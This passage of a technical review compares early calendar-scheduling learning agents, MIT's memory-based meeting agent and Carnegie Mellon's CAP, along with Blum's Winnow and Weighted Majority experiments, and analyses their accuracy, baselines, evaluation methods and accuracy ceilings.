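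Kozierok and Maes called this reinforcement learning. The term usually refers to a program that learns from rewards and has to work out which of its choices led to them. Here the user identified the cause, so the agent needed far fewer trials but relied on her being right. An adviser might accept a student's invitation because her week was empty, then tell the agent that the student was more important than his rating indicated. The student's higher rating would still affect the agent's predictions when her weeks filled up again.

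### Proposing a time for a group

The agent also used the ratings when a user asked it to find a time for several people. It listed the slots when everyone was free, with possible starts every fifteen minutes. If there were none, it looked for slots when all mandatory attendees were free.

Each participant's agent then turned its prediction for every slot into a rating from 0 to 100, high for a confident "accept" and low for a confident "decline". This lets the agent use the same memory to estimate preferences that nobody has entered, but it takes many predictions. A one-hour meeting can start at 29 different times between nine and five, so each agent would have to make 145 predictions for a completely free working week.

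The agent that had started the search combined the answers with this formula:

$$\text{convenience}(t_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_{ji}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is person $i$'s preference for time $t_k$, and $q_{ji}$ is the importance person $j$ assigns to person $i$, from −100 to 100. The inner sum is the total importance others assign to person $i$. Everyone's self-rating is 0, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to be important.

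Suppose a professor, a graduate student and an undergraduate want to meet, and they have rated one another as follows.

| Person giving the ratings | Professor | Graduate student | Undergraduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Graduate student | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Undergraduate | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total importance** | **170** | **70** | **30** |

Their agents have estimated these preferences for the two available times.

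| Person | Tuesday at 10 | Thursday at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 40 | 90 |
| Graduate student | 90 | 50 |
| Undergraduate | 100 | 20 |

The convenience of Tuesday is $170 \times 40 + 70 \times 90 + 30 \times 100 = 16{,}100$, and that of Thursday is $170 \times 90 + 70 \times 50 + 30 \times 20 = 19{,}400$, so the agent proposes Thursday. With equal weights, Tuesday would have scored higher, 230 to 160, because both students prefer it.

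Negative ratings can make the formula favor times that a person dislikes. If both of the others rated the undergraduate at −50, his total would be −100, and a time would score worse the better it suited him. Kozierok and Maes presumably did not want this. If the neutral rating is zero, as the scale suggests, every total also starts at zero, and all the times tie until somebody's ratings change. Adding 100 to each rating of another person would solve both problems.

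Each agent also had to send its user's ratings of the other participants to the agent that was looking for a time. In a research group, a student's agent could therefore receive the professor's ratings of how much each student matters. Kozierok and Maes did not discuss whether the student could read them.

### Remembered cases compared with rules

The MIT researchers thought their method had several advantages over Carnegie Mellon's, the most important being that it discarded no information. A CAP rule might give thirty minutes for meetings with one person from a certain department. If the exceptions all fell in weeks with a grant deadline, they would lower the rule's success rate a little, but the rule would contain nothing about the deadlines. The MIT agent stored each exception with all its details and could retrieve it when a sufficiently similar invitation arrived.

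This is a reasonable argument, but an exception may also be an accident. The adviser might decline an invitation because she has a cold, and that case would be stored like any other. Consulting five cases instead of one gives some protection against this. Kozierok and Maes wrote only that their method "potentially makes better predictions", and they didn't run both methods on the same meetings.

Maes and Kozierok also preferred cases because they make good explanations. An adviser could look at the earlier invitations behind a suggestion without having to learn a language for writing or reading rules. Fleming and Cohen thought the MIT agents communicated too little for users to understand or trust them. They wanted explanations that summed up the past cases in an English sentence, and they proposed a separate list of firm rules that the user could inspect at any time. Their criticism seems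 fair for habits that are easy to state. An adviser who never meets anyone on Friday mornings would rather read that in a sentence than infer it from five declined invitations.

Another claimed advantage of the MIT agent was that it could estimate how good each suggestion was. The difference from CAP is smaller than it appears, because CAP recorded how often each rule had been right, and a program could use that record to decide when not to make a suggestion.

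The researchers accepted that the MIT agent needed more computation for each suggestion than a rule learner, which does most of its work in advance. The agent had to compare every new invitation with every case in memory. With 500 cases and 32 features, that means 16,000 comparisons of values. The number grows in proportion to the number of cases, which the agent limited by deleting the oldest ones. Replies to invitations are rarely urgent, so the delay hardly mattered. Updating the feature weights and the differences between values was much slower, taking time proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the agent did this only about once a day, preferably at night.

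The two 1993 papers differ on how soon the agent could learn from the user's actions. According to Kozierok and Maes, it could not do so until the next day. Maes and Kozierok wrote that a new case was stored immediately and could influence the next prediction, and that only the weights had to wait for the overnight update. The second account fits the method better, since storing a case requires no recalculation. If so, the MIT agent would have avoided most of the delay that, by Blum's estimate, lowered CAP's accuracy by a few percentage points. An adviser who turned down a Friday meeting in the morning could see the effect that afternoon, although a feature value that first appeared in that invitation would have no statistics until the overnight update.

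## Measuring how often the predictions were right

In the fullest results Mitchell's group published, CAP's suggestions matched the user's choice 47 percent of the time. The MIT papers give no comparable figure. They contain graphs of individual predictions from a simulation in which the researchers wrote both the invitations and the replies.

### Seven agents in an invented office

Kozierok and Maes had also decided who in their simulated research group had reasons to meet whom, and roughly how often. They gave the agents the invitations and the scripted replies, and recorded what each agent predicted.

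The published graphs cover seven agents, although the group had eight members. Each point on a graph is one prediction. Its height gives the agent's confidence, and its symbol shows whether the prediction was right. The graphs leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were "essentially random". The longest graphs extend to only about fifty predictions.

Maes and Kozierok report that all seven agents came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The confidence result is at least as important as the accuracy. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be useful if it has low confidence in its wrong predictions, because the user's thresholds will keep it from acting on them.

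"Mostly correct" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent, and neither paper gives a count or a default baseline. If one of the invented students accepted 40 of her 50 invitations, a program that always predicted "accept" would also be mostly correct. The numbers of predictions are also small. An agent that got 12 of its last 15 predictions right would score 80 percent, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent.

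The graphs show errors becoming rarer over time. Learning should produce this decline, but so would easier invitations toward the end. The researchers could have checked this by running the same requests in several orders, but they described only one series.

They described the users of agents 1 and 2 as having the most complex and idiosyncratic habits, and the user of agent 3 as having the simplest. The users of agents 4 to 6 had complex but well-defined habits, and those agents improved fairly steadily.

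Agent 7's user had unusual preferences, which should have made prediction hard, but also disliked setting up weekly meetings. A weekly meeting needs one invitation for the whole semester, whereas arranging the same meetings one at a time might take fifteen. Agent 7 therefore received many similar requests, which made it easier to identify the features that mattered. So the number of examples an agent gets depends partly on how its user books meetings, and an accuracy figure that counts every invitation equally will be higher for users who repeatedly answer similar invitations.

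The simulation also doesn't show how much the stored cases and the adjustable ratings each contributed to the program's success, because the researchers didn't test them separately. They didn't explain how the simulated users answered when an agent asked whether a rating had caused a mistake.

Kozierok and Maes used agent 1's graph to show where its user might set her "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. They planned to give every user such a graph, which would help because the confidence numbers mean little on their own. But they drew agent 1's thresholds after seeing which predictions had failed, which made it much easier to place them above the mistakes. A fair test would set the thresholds using the first half of the predictions and count the mistakes above them in the second half.

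### Two attempts to find a time for everybody

Twice during the simulation, about one third and two thirds of the way through, the researchers had the agents find a time in a given week for the whole group to meet. The agents found an acceptable slot both times. The first suited everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but they could still attend, and a manual check found no better slot for the group.

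That manual check makes this the most convincing part of the MIT results, because it compares the agents' choice with the best one available. However, it covered only two meetings, and the first trial may have been easy. If most of the free slots that week were convenient for everyone, even a program that picked one at random would probably have succeeded. The researchers didn't report how many of the free slots were convenient for everyone.

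Maes and Kozierok planned to observe and interview the people trying the agent in their office. Neither 1993 paper includes results from that trial, and neither does Middleton's later survey. The published evidence that the agent could predict a real person's replies therefore comes from invented replies.

### Learned rules against hand-written ones

The Carnegie Mellon group could test CAP on a real secretary's decisions. Its early experiments compared learned rules with hand-written ones. This comparison was sensible because a learning apprentice was supposed to replace hand-written rules.

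Mitchell reported in 1991 that learned rules and hand-written rules predicted two fields about equally well. Even a tie supported his argument about cost, because the learned rules didn't need a programmer to write them.

*A Personal Learning Apprentice* (Dent, Boticario and colleagues, 1992) described CAP's first field tests. The program now had two competing learners, a decision tree and a neural network. The experiments concentrated on location, duration and day of the week. Kozierok and Maes summarized the results as showing that learning assistants "often out-perform hand-coded systems".

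How impressive it is to beat hand-written rules depends on who wrote them and how hard they tried. Rules written in an afternoon would be easier to beat than rules written after a week of interviewing the secretary. Rules written once also go out of date, while CAP's learner got new examples every day, so its advantage should grow the longer a trial lasts. This is a benefit of learning, but a programmer could reduce the advantage by revising the rules each semester. The results are also limited to one secretary's decisions about one calendar.

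### Two faculty members' calendars

Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994), in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, reported results for two faculty members, users A and B, across all four fields. Averaged over the users and fields, CAP's suggestions were exactly right 47 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the default baseline.

Learning therefore roughly doubled the number of correct suggestions, but it removed only about 30 percent of the errors, since the default gets 76 of every 100 suggestions wrong and CAP gets 53 wrong. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons will probably misjudge how much learning helped.

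The average also covers very different tasks, with accuracy ranging from 31 percent for user B's start times to 69 percent for the same user's durations. Durations have fewer likely values than start times and probably a higher baseline, so the gap doesn't show that CAP had learned more about them.

Results from only two users can't show how much accuracy varies from person to person, and more years of the same two calendars wouldn't help. Both users were faculty members at one university, where courses and seminars repeat every week. CAP might be much less useful to a salesperson who rarely meets the same client twice.

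### Making fewer suggestions to get more of them right

CAP could raise its accuracy by using only its better rules and leaving the field blank when none of them applied. In one set of 52 rules for predicting location, a single rule applied to 33 percent of the meetings and was right in 95 percent of those. All 52 together covered nearly every meeting but were right only 67 percent of the time, which means the other 51 were right for only a little more than half of the remaining meetings.

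(The 95 percent may be slightly flattering. The best of 52 rules has usually been lucky as well as good, and some of its luck will run out on later meetings.)

Mitchell and colleagues also measured what happened when CAP used a higher threshold for making suggestions. For user A, accuracy rose from 52 to 79 percent, but the share of cases in which CAP made a suggestion fell from 99 to 32 percent.

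| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 51 | 25 |
| Wrong suggestions | 48 | 7 |
| No suggestion | 1 | 68 |

The higher threshold withholds 41 wrong suggestions and 26 correct ones, so about 39 percent of the withheld suggestions were right. That accuracy is poor but still useful.

Whether to withhold them depends on what a mistake costs. Let $b$ be the effort a correct suggestion saves and $c$ the effort a wrong one causes. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being right, making it is worthwhile on average when

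$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

When CAP only fills in a field that the secretary is about to check, she just has to glance at a wrong value and type the right one, which she would have had to type anyway. If $c$ is a quarter of $b$, any suggestion with more than a 20 percent chance of being right is worth showing, and CAP should use the low bar. If CAP booked the meeting by itself, a mistake could send a student to an empty room. If $c$ were nine times $b$, a suggestion would need to be right more than 90 percent of the time, and even user A's high bar, at 79 percent, would be too low.

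The MIT agent's separate thresholds for suggesting and acting fit this formula well. Blum later used other learning methods to get higher scores than CAP's, and he also judged his programs partly by how much coverage they lost to gain accuracy.

### Good enough for advice

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that CAP's predictions were good enough to offer as advice but not to schedule every meeting without human involvement. The 47 percent average understates how strongly their results support this conclusion.

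The average counts each field separately, but a meeting is scheduled correctly only if all four fields are right. CAP predicted User B's start times correctly 31 percent of the time, so if it had suggested all four fields for each of this user's meetings, at most 31 percent of the meetings could have been completely right. The actual share was probably lower, because reaching 31 percent would require the other three fields to be right every time the start time was.

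CAP's individual predictions would also have been worse if it had worked alone. It used the day of the week to predict the start time, and a secretary entering a meeting had already supplied or corrected the day by then. Without her, CAP would have had to rely on its own guess. If it guessed the wrong day, it could also get the start time wrong by suggesting the hour that usually went with that day.

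These problems hardly matter when the program only gives advice. If it suggests the right value for two fields out of four, the secretary has less to type, and she corrects each mistake before it affects the next field.

### Replaying old meetings

Mitchell and colleagues had improved the learner since collecting the data, so for the 1994 figures they ran the old meetings through the new version and compared its suggestions with what the users had entered at the time. The users hadn't seen these suggestions.

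Replaying data is a good way to compare learners because the researchers can test every version on the same meetings, and can try a new idea in hours instead of waiting another year. But replay measures whether a suggestion matches a past decision, which isn't quite the same as whether the user would have accepted it.

This can make the score too low, because the secretary might have been perfectly happy with a suggestion that differs from what she entered.

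It can also make the score too high. The secretary saw suggestions from the earlier version of CAP while she entered the original meetings. If it suggested sixty minutes and she accepted without much thought, sixty minutes was recorded as her choice. The improved learner's prediction of sixty minutes would then count as correct, even though the earlier version had influenced that choice. This effect should be strongest for fields the user doesn't care much about.

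Nobody can tell from the replay alone which effect was larger. A live trial could estimate the influence of suggestions by hiding them for, say, one meeting in five, chosen at random. CAP would still compute and store the hidden suggestions. If the visible ones matched the secretary's choices 60 percent of the time and the hidden ones only 50 percent, seeing the suggestion presumably changed her entry to CAP's value in about one meeting in ten. That number wouldn't show whether she was being agreeable or careless, but she could look at some of those meetings afterward and say whether she regretted the choice.

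Reusing the same data in replays carries another risk. If CAP's designers compared training window sizes on the same two calendars they used for the final results, the size they chose may have fitted quirks of those calendars. The effect is likely to be small with one setting and many hundreds of meetings, but it grows with every feature list and learning method the researchers try. Setting aside the last few months of each calendar until the design is finished would avoid it.

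### Exact or acceptable

Exact-match accuracy is popular because a computer can calculate it from old records, and two researchers with the same records will get the same answer. For a room or a day of the week, it is usually close to what the user cares about. It is harsher on start times, where several answers may be equally good.

How far a predicted start time is from the chosen one is a poor measure of how much someone would mind the difference. Accepting any start within half an hour of the chosen one would count 2:00 as correct when the secretary entered 2:30. But it would also count 12:30 as correct when she entered 1:00 to leave time for lunch, and it could reject ten o'clock on a day when her employer was free from nine to five and didn't care when the meeting was.

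Asking the user is more direct. She could mark each suggestion as what she wanted, acceptable, or wrong, but this would add work to every meeting, and the main attraction of a learning apprentice is that it doesn't. A researcher could instead ask her about a small random sample of the inexact suggestions and estimate how many were acceptable. If 20 of 50 sampled suggestions were acceptable, CAP's 47 percent exact match would correspond to roughly 68 percent acceptable overall.

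Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable when getting help. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, a developer of software agents said that people give up some accuracy whenever they delegate to a person or a program, because a task "will never be done quite the way you want". An employer who lets a secretary manage her calendar accepts this. She would be annoyed by a meeting at seven in the morning, but she doesn't check whether the secretary picked the exact slot she would have chosen.

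Acceptability is better evidence of usefulness than exact matches are, but it should not be the only measure. A program could score well by always suggesting something inoffensive, such as an hour on Wednesday afternoon, without having learned anything about its user, so exact matches are better evidence of learning.

### Choosing a baseline

Predicting the most common recent value is a fair minimum baseline, but it is not hard to beat in a calendar because it ignores who is coming. A tougher baseline would repeat whatever the user chose for the last meeting with the same people, or use the most common value if there was no such meeting. A programmer could write this in an afternoon, and it would get most weekly meetings right from the second week on.

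If CAP beat that baseline by a wide margin, its rules must have captured patterns that apply to more than one person, such as the habit of scheduling an hour for research programmers. If the two programs were about equally accurate, CAP's rules would mostly be repeating the details of the previous meeting. Comparing CAP with the default baseline can't distinguish these cases, because both programs would easily beat it.

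For replies to invitations, the obvious baselines are "always accept" and "accept unless there is a conflict". The second would probably predict replies well for many people, and the MIT agents would have needed to be more accurate to justify their thirty-two features.

### Testing in the order things happened

Researchers often test a learning program by shuffling the examples, training on some and testing on the rest. With calendar data, this makes the task too easy. If a seminar meets fifteen times in a semester, about ten of those meetings will fall in the training set and five in the test set. The program can then predict a September meeting from one in November. In actual use, it would have to suggest a room for the first meeting before it had seen any of the others.

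The realistic way to measure accuracy is to go through the calendar in order. The program predicts a day's meetings, and the researchers score the predictions before it learns from what the user chose. This lets them use every meeting for both testing and training, and a graph of the scores shows when the program does badly as well as how often.

CAP's nightly procedure split past meetings at random into training and test sets, which was reasonable for deciding which conditions to drop from a rule. But both sets came from the same weeks, so a rule probably did a little better on the test meetings than it would on new meetings the next day.

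People who tried other methods on CAP's data noticed the difference. Freitag supplied a version of the data for predicting the day of the week, with 32 features for each meeting, six possible answers, and separate training and test files. Ronny Kohavi, a machine-learning researcher, noticed signs of drift and added a warning that the test set came from a different population than the training set. Caruana and Freitag confirmed this.

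Most methods for estimating accuracy assume that the training and test examples come from the same population. When they don't, a bad test score could have two causes. The user's habits may have changed, so rules that used to work now predict the wrong day. Or the habits may be the same, but the mix of meetings has changed.

The second reason can have a surprisingly large effect. Imagine that a program is right about 95 percent of regular group meetings and 30 percent of meetings with visitors. If 80 percent of the meetings in the training period are group meetings, its overall accuracy there is

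$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$$

If only 40 percent of the meetings in the test period are group meetings, accuracy falls to

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.56$$

The program's score has dropped 26 percentage points, although every rule is as good as before. Separate scores for group meetings and visitors would show this, because neither would have changed. If the score for group meetings had dropped too, the likely cause would be drift, and the program would need to replace its rules.

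Mixing Kohavi's two files and splitting them again at random would remove the mismatch between the training and test sets, and would probably raise the score. But the score would no longer estimate how well the program does on future meetings, and it would hide the dips in CAP's accuracy when the semester changed.

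## Finding what kept accuracy from rising

CAP was wrong slightly more than half the time, and Mitchell and colleagues thought some of its errors had causes other than their learning method. Several meeting times might suit the user equally well, so the one she picked was partly chance. CAP had no information about which rooms were free. Some events also happened only once and resembled nothing in CAP's records.

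If these explanations account for most of the errors, CAP was already near its *accuracy ceiling*, the highest exact-match accuracy any predictor could reach from the recorded features, and a better learning method would have helped little. But a weak learner could get the same score even if the ceiling were much higher, so we can't tell from the score alone whether CAP was near its ceiling.

### How indifference and missing facts limit a predictor

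A program sees only the recorded features $x$ of a meeting. If the user chooses the value $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$ in that situation, the program can do no better than suggest the most probable value every time. The ceiling is therefore

$$\text{ceiling} = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

Take a professor who has regular meetings for a third of her calendar, and whose start times for those a program can predict 95 percent of the time. For every other meeting, four free slots suit her equally well and she picks one at random. A program that always names one of the four will be right a quarter of the time, and no cleverer strategy improves on that. The ceiling is

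$$\tfrac13 \times 0.95 + \tfrac23 \times 0.25 \approx 0.48$$

A score of 47 percent, CAP's average, would be close to the ceiling for this professor but poor for a user whose ceiling was 80 percent.

The example depends on her picking at random. Someone who doesn't care which of four slots she gets may still take the earliest one every time, and then a program can predict her perfectly. So showing that several times were equally good doesn't explain the limit on accuracy unless the choice among them was also unpredictable.

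Missing information about rooms also lowers the ceiling, but the designers could do something about it. Suppose that two of the professor's four slots never have a free room, and that it is a different two each time. A program that could look up the rooms would be guessing between two slots instead of four, and its ceiling would rise from 48 to 65 percent. No learning method could get there without the room bookings. Koychev, in *Tracking Changing User Interests through Prior-Leaning of Context*, a later study of the same calendar data, also listed room availability among the hidden conditions, along with the preferences of the other people at the meeting. (The MIT agent could at least ask the other participants' agents about those.)

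One-time events limit accuracy for a different reason. The features of a visit from a funder may completely determine the right room and length, and an experienced secretary might get both right. CAP would still get them wrong because it had no earlier visit to learn from. Such events limit any program that knows only one person's past meetings, but they aren't a low ceiling by the strict definition, since a predictor with the right knowledge could succeed.

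If a program scores 60 percent on a large set of meetings, the ceiling on accuracy is at least about 60 percent, but a program's failure to reach 60 doesn't show where the ceiling is. The Carnegie Mellon group had tried a neural network and other kinds of decision tree without getting better results. They could safely conclude from this that higher accuracy was impossible with that data only if the methods didn't share a weakness.

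### Thousands of two-condition rules

Blum in effect tested the conclusion by running two quite different methods on the group's data, which consisted of 1,685 of Mitchell's meetings and 554 of a second user's. He gave both methods the meetings in chronological order.

His more successful program was a variant of Winnow, a method that Nick Littlestone had published in 1988. It consists of a large number of very simple predictors, which Blum called *specialists*. Each specialist has two conditions, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student", and makes a prediction only when both hold. For each meeting, the program does the following:

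1. Find every specialist whose two conditions both hold. Create a new one, with a weight of 1, for any pair of values that hasn't occurred together before.
2. Have each of the older specialists vote for the value that the user chose most often in the last five meetings that met its conditions. The new ones abstain.
3. Add up the votes, counting each according to the specialist's weight, and suggest the value with the highest total.
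4. Once the user has chosen, halve the weight of every specialist that voted for something else.
5. If the program's suggestion was wrong, multiply the weight of every specialist that voted for the right value by 3/2.
6. Store the user's choice in the memory of every specialist whose conditions held.

Lunch with a graduate student illustrates how the weights work. Many specialists apply to it, and three of them might be these, each with its original weight.

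| Conditions | Vote | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student, one attendee | office | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graduate student, in the user's group | office | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graduate student, at lunchtime | cafeteria | 1 | 1.5 |

The office wins by two votes to one, but the user chooses the cafeteria. After that one mistake, the cafeteria wins by 1.5 to 1 the next time she has lunch with a student. If she sees the student at three o'clock instead, the lunchtime specialist abstains and the program still suggests her office.

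Step 5 raises weights only after the program has made a mistake. As Blum described it, this rewards a specialist for being right when the program should have paid more attention to it. Blum also tried raising the weights every time a specialist was right, and accuracy dropped significantly. The likely reason is that specialists for common, easy meetings would gain weight by agreeing with all the others, and would then outvote the few that cover an exception.

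CAP's ranked list of rules had no such protection. If a rule that puts all meetings with students in the office was right 90 percent of the time, and a rule that puts lunches with students in the cafeteria was right 80 percent of the time, CAP would use the office rule even for lunches with students, where the cafeteria rule is more accurate.

Blum's other program used Weighted Majority, a method by Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. It has one predictor, or *expert*, for each pair of features rather than each pair of values. For example, the expert for event type and attendees' position keeps a table with a row for every combination it has seen. It predicts the most common of the last five choices in the relevant row. If the combination is new, it predicts the most common value overall, so it never abstains. Each mistake halves an expert's weight, which never increases.

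This amounts to a search for the two most useful features. For the location of Mitchell's meetings, they turned out to be the number of people and the type of seminar. The weakness is that each expert has only one weight for its whole table. The type of seminar may determine the room for seminars but be useless for other meetings, and Weighted Majority can't give the same expert a high weight for seminars and a low weight for everything else.

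Both programs were fast. With 34 features, Winnow had 59,731 specialists by the end of Mitchell's calendar, but only 561 of them applied to any one meeting. All 1,685 predictions took about a minute and a half on a workstation of the time, and about thirty seconds with the smaller feature sets.

Weighted Majority could also save time by discarding experts whose weight had fallen too far below the best expert's. Discarding them at one ten-thousandth of the best weight, after fourteen more mistakes than the best expert, barely lowered accuracy in predicting the day of the week (55.4 percent instead of 55.8). Discarding them at one hundredth, after seven more mistakes, cut accuracy to 51.7 percent, evidently because some experts that did badly at first were worth keeping.

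### The scores

Blum ran both programs first with the features that CAP's learner had used for each field, then with his larger set of 34. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| | CAP | Winnow | Winnow, 34 features | Weighted Majority | Weighted Majority, 34 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mitchell** | | | | | |
| Location | 64 | 75 | 76 | 70 | 74 |
| Duration | 63 | 71 | 74 | 64 | 73 |
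| Start time | 34 | 51 | 53 | 39 | 50 |
| Day of week | 50 | 57 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| Average | 53 | 63 | 65 | 57 | 63 |
| **Second user** | | | | | |
| Location | 33 | 71 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| Duration | 69 | 73 | 75 | 69 | 69 |
| Start time | 32 | 58 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| Day of week | 37 | 47 | 48 | 43 | 45 |
| Average | 43 | 62 | 63 | 58 | 58 |

With the same features as CAP, Winnow was more accurate for both users and all four fields. Chance can't explain most of this advantage. If a program is right half the time, chance would typically move its score by about 1.2 percentage points over Mitchell's meetings and 2.1 over the second user's. A difference of one or two points in a single field, like most of those between the two Winnow columns, therefore means little.

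The group's explanation about equally good choices is most plausible for start times. CAP got 66% of Mitchell's start times wrong, while Winnow got 49% wrong with the same features. For the second user, the error rate fell from 68% to 42%. So at least a quarter of CAP's errors on Mitchell's start times, and more than a third of those on the second user's, came from the way CAP learned. The users' indifference may explain some of the remaining errors.

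Adding conditions to Blum's rules didn't help much. Weighted Majority averaged 60 percent accuracy for each user with experts that looked at three features, better than with two but worse than Winnow. Winnow gained little from rules with three conditions and did much worse with rules that had only one. Blum wrote that these methods are good at "learning simple things really well", and they seem to have suited scheduling.

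### Dividing up the gain

Besides its method, Winnow had the advantage of learning from each meeting immediately. Blum's test with overnight updates separates the two effects, and his results for Mitchell's calendar divide the twelve-point improvement as follows:

| Program | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 53 | |
| Winnow, updated nightly | 59 | 6 |
| Winnow, updated at once | 63 | 4 |
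| Winnow, updated at once, 34 features | 65 | 2 |

Half of the gain therefore came from changing the method while keeping CAP's features and timetable. How the other half divides between the larger set of features and updating immediately depends somewhat on the order in which the changes are made. With nightly updates, the larger set of features added three points instead of two, which leaves three for updating immediately.

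The method mattered even more for the second user. Winnow with nightly updates averaged 56 percent against CAP's 43, and immediate updates raised its average to 62. But when Winnow could update only at night, the larger set of features lowered its average from 56 to 51, even though the method is good at ignoring useless features.

Blum also wanted to know how much of the learning came from adjusting the weights. Winnow's specialists learn even if their weights never change, because each one stores the last five choices. So he fixed all the weights at 1, which gave every specialist an equal vote.

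| | Weights adjusted | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, updated at once | 63 | 52 |
| Mitchell, updated nightly | 59 | 44 |
| Second user, updated at once | 62 | 56 |
| Second user, updated nightly | 56 | 32 |

Freezing the weights lowered accuracy for the two users by 11 and 6 points with immediate updates, and by 15 and 24 points with nightly ones. With frozen weights and nightly updates, the program was much less accurate than CAP for both users. Memories of five meetings were clearly not enough on their own, and the weights mattered most when those memories were out of date.

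The frozen version also helps explain why Winnow did better than Weighted Majority. With equal votes, the two programs are the same apart from small technical details. On Mitchell's calendar, adjusting the weights raised average accuracy from 52 to 57 percent in Weighted Majority and to 63 percent in Winnow. Winnow's use of separate weights for separate situations, and of extra weight for specialists that are right when the program is wrong, therefore added about six points in total.

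Blum thought the way the programs stored old meetings also mattered. A useful but rare event could drop out of CAP's 180-meeting window before it happened again. In Blum's programs, the specialist for a particular seminar keeps the last five sessions of that seminar, however long ago they took place. His experiments don't isolate this effect, because he never gave Winnow a window of 180 meetings or gave CAP's tree learner a longer memory for rare events.

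### The second user's rooms

CAP predicted the second user's locations correctly 33 percent of the time, while Winnow scored 71 percent from the same features, so at least 38 of CAP's 67 errors in every hundred predictions were avoidable. Missing information about rooms can have caused at most the other 29. Without Winnow's score, one could have reasonably explained CAP's low accuracy by the number of rooms on a campus, room swaps at short notice, and CAP's inability to look up which rooms were free.

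Blum's controls show that either immediate updates or adjustable weights were enough to get most of this improvement. Winnow predicted 62 percent of the rooms correctly with nightly updates, and 65 percent with frozen weights but immediate updates. With both nightly updates and frozen weights, it predicted only 29 percent correctly.

Immediate updates raised accuracy from the frozen version's 29 percent to 65 percent, which is odd, since few people change their habits in a day. Perhaps the second user entered related meetings in batches. Someone who books a series of seminars in one sitting types the same room again and again. A program that learns at once needs to get the room wrong only once or twice, while one that updates at night may get it wrong for the entire series. Blum didn't investigate this. If it is the explanation, even a program that repeated the last room entered for that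 type of event might have done well.

### Which suggestions to leave out

Both programs could get a larger share of their suggestions right by making fewer of them, but Winnow was better at choosing which ones to keep. The average scores don't show this further difference.

For this purpose, Blum had each specialist divide its vote. If three of a specialist's last five meetings were on Friday and two were on Monday, it gives three fifths of its weight to Friday and two fifths to Monday. The program makes a suggestion only if the leading value gets a minimum share of all the votes. Dividing the votes worked better than having each specialist vote for a single value, because a specialist with a mixed record is no longer treated as fully confident.

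When Winnow suggested durations for half of Mitchell's meetings, 86 percent of its suggestions were correct. CAP got about 70 percent right at the same coverage and did not exceed 74 percent at any coverage. For every hundred meetings, Winnow would therefore make 43 correct suggestions and 7 wrong ones at this coverage, compared with about 35 and 15 for CAP.

This also suggests that most of the remaining errors were in the less predictable half of the durations. Winnow was right about 71 percent of the time when it had to predict every duration, so if it got 86 percent of the more predictable half right, it must have got about 56 percent of the other half right. The professor's calendar in the earlier example is similarly uneven, with a predictable part and a part that is close to guesswork. But a learner that had mastered only half of a calendar would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't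 prove that accuracy had reached a ceiling.

Confidence was less reliable for the day of the week. As Blum required larger majorities, accuracy on the days of Mitchell's meetings eventually fell somewhat, and Blum couldn't explain why. Developers would need to check for this problem before letting an assistant book meetings by itself whenever nearly all its specialists agree.

### What the theory promises

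Winnow had a following among theorists because they could prove limits on its mistakes. Blum proved one for his variant. Suppose that $r$ specialists are never wrong, that at least one of them applies to every meeting, and that at most $n$ specialists apply to any one meeting. The number of mistakes is then at most

$$2r \log_{3/2}(3n)$$

CAP used sixteen features to predict the day of the week, so $n$ is 120, the number of pairs. If ten perfect rules covered all of Mitchell's meetings, Winnow would make at most about 290 mistakes. It got 43 percent of his 1,685 days wrong, or about 725, so his choice of days didn't follow any ten perfect two-condition rules. By the same formula, covering his meetings would take at least 25 such rules. This doesn't show whether the exceptions came from changing habits, from indifference or from facts that CAP never recorded.

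The assumption that some rules are never wrong is unrealistic for a calendar. In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, removed it. They compared a program's total loss, a measure of how bad its predictions were, with that of the best fixed mixture of its specialists, chosen with hindsight. For one common measure, and for a mixture $u$ of which the same share $U$ applies in every case, their result is

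$$\text{loss of program} \le \text{loss of } u + \frac{\text{RE}(u \,\|\, p)}{U}$$

RE, the relative entropy, measures how far the mixture is from the program's initial weights $p$. When those weights are equal, RE is at most the logarithm of the number of specialists, so a program can use tens of thousands of them. The result holds for any sequence of events, even if the user is erratic.

This guarantee compares the program only with the specialists it has. If none of them has a condition about room bookings, the best mixture won't use room bookings either, and the program can nearly match it while being far less accurate than a predictor that does use them. Freund and colleagues reported no scores on the calendar data.

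### Two programs with the same average

Koychev's program grew trees with ID3, the method CAP used, but chose the training meetings differently. It first learned from recent meetings, then picked out older meetings that fitted the pattern it had learned, and grew its final tree from those. On Mitchell's calendar, it averaged 65 percent accuracy, the same as Blum's best result.

The results for the separate fields show that an accuracy reached by two unrelated methods is not necessarily the highest possible.

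| Field | Possible values | CAP | Winnow, 34 features | Koychev's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 142 | 64 | 76 | 67 |
| Duration | 13 | 63 | 74 | 79 |
| Start time | 21 | 34 | 53 | 48 |
| Day of week | 6 | 50 | 57 | 66 |
| Average | | 53 | 65 | 65 |

Winnow was better at predicting locations and start times, and Koychev's program was better at durations and days. Using the better program for each field would give an average of 68.5 percent, so the equal averages are a coincidence. A field with many possible values isn't necessarily hard to predict, since Winnow did better at choosing among 142 locations than among six days.

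The comparison slightly favors Koychev because he chose the number of recent meetings separately for each field, according to what worked best on this same calendar. His list of features also includes duration, day, location and start time, the fields to be predicted. If his trees could use the start time and location to predict the day, they had an easier task than CAP or Winnow, and his 66 percent for days is not strictly comparable with their scores.

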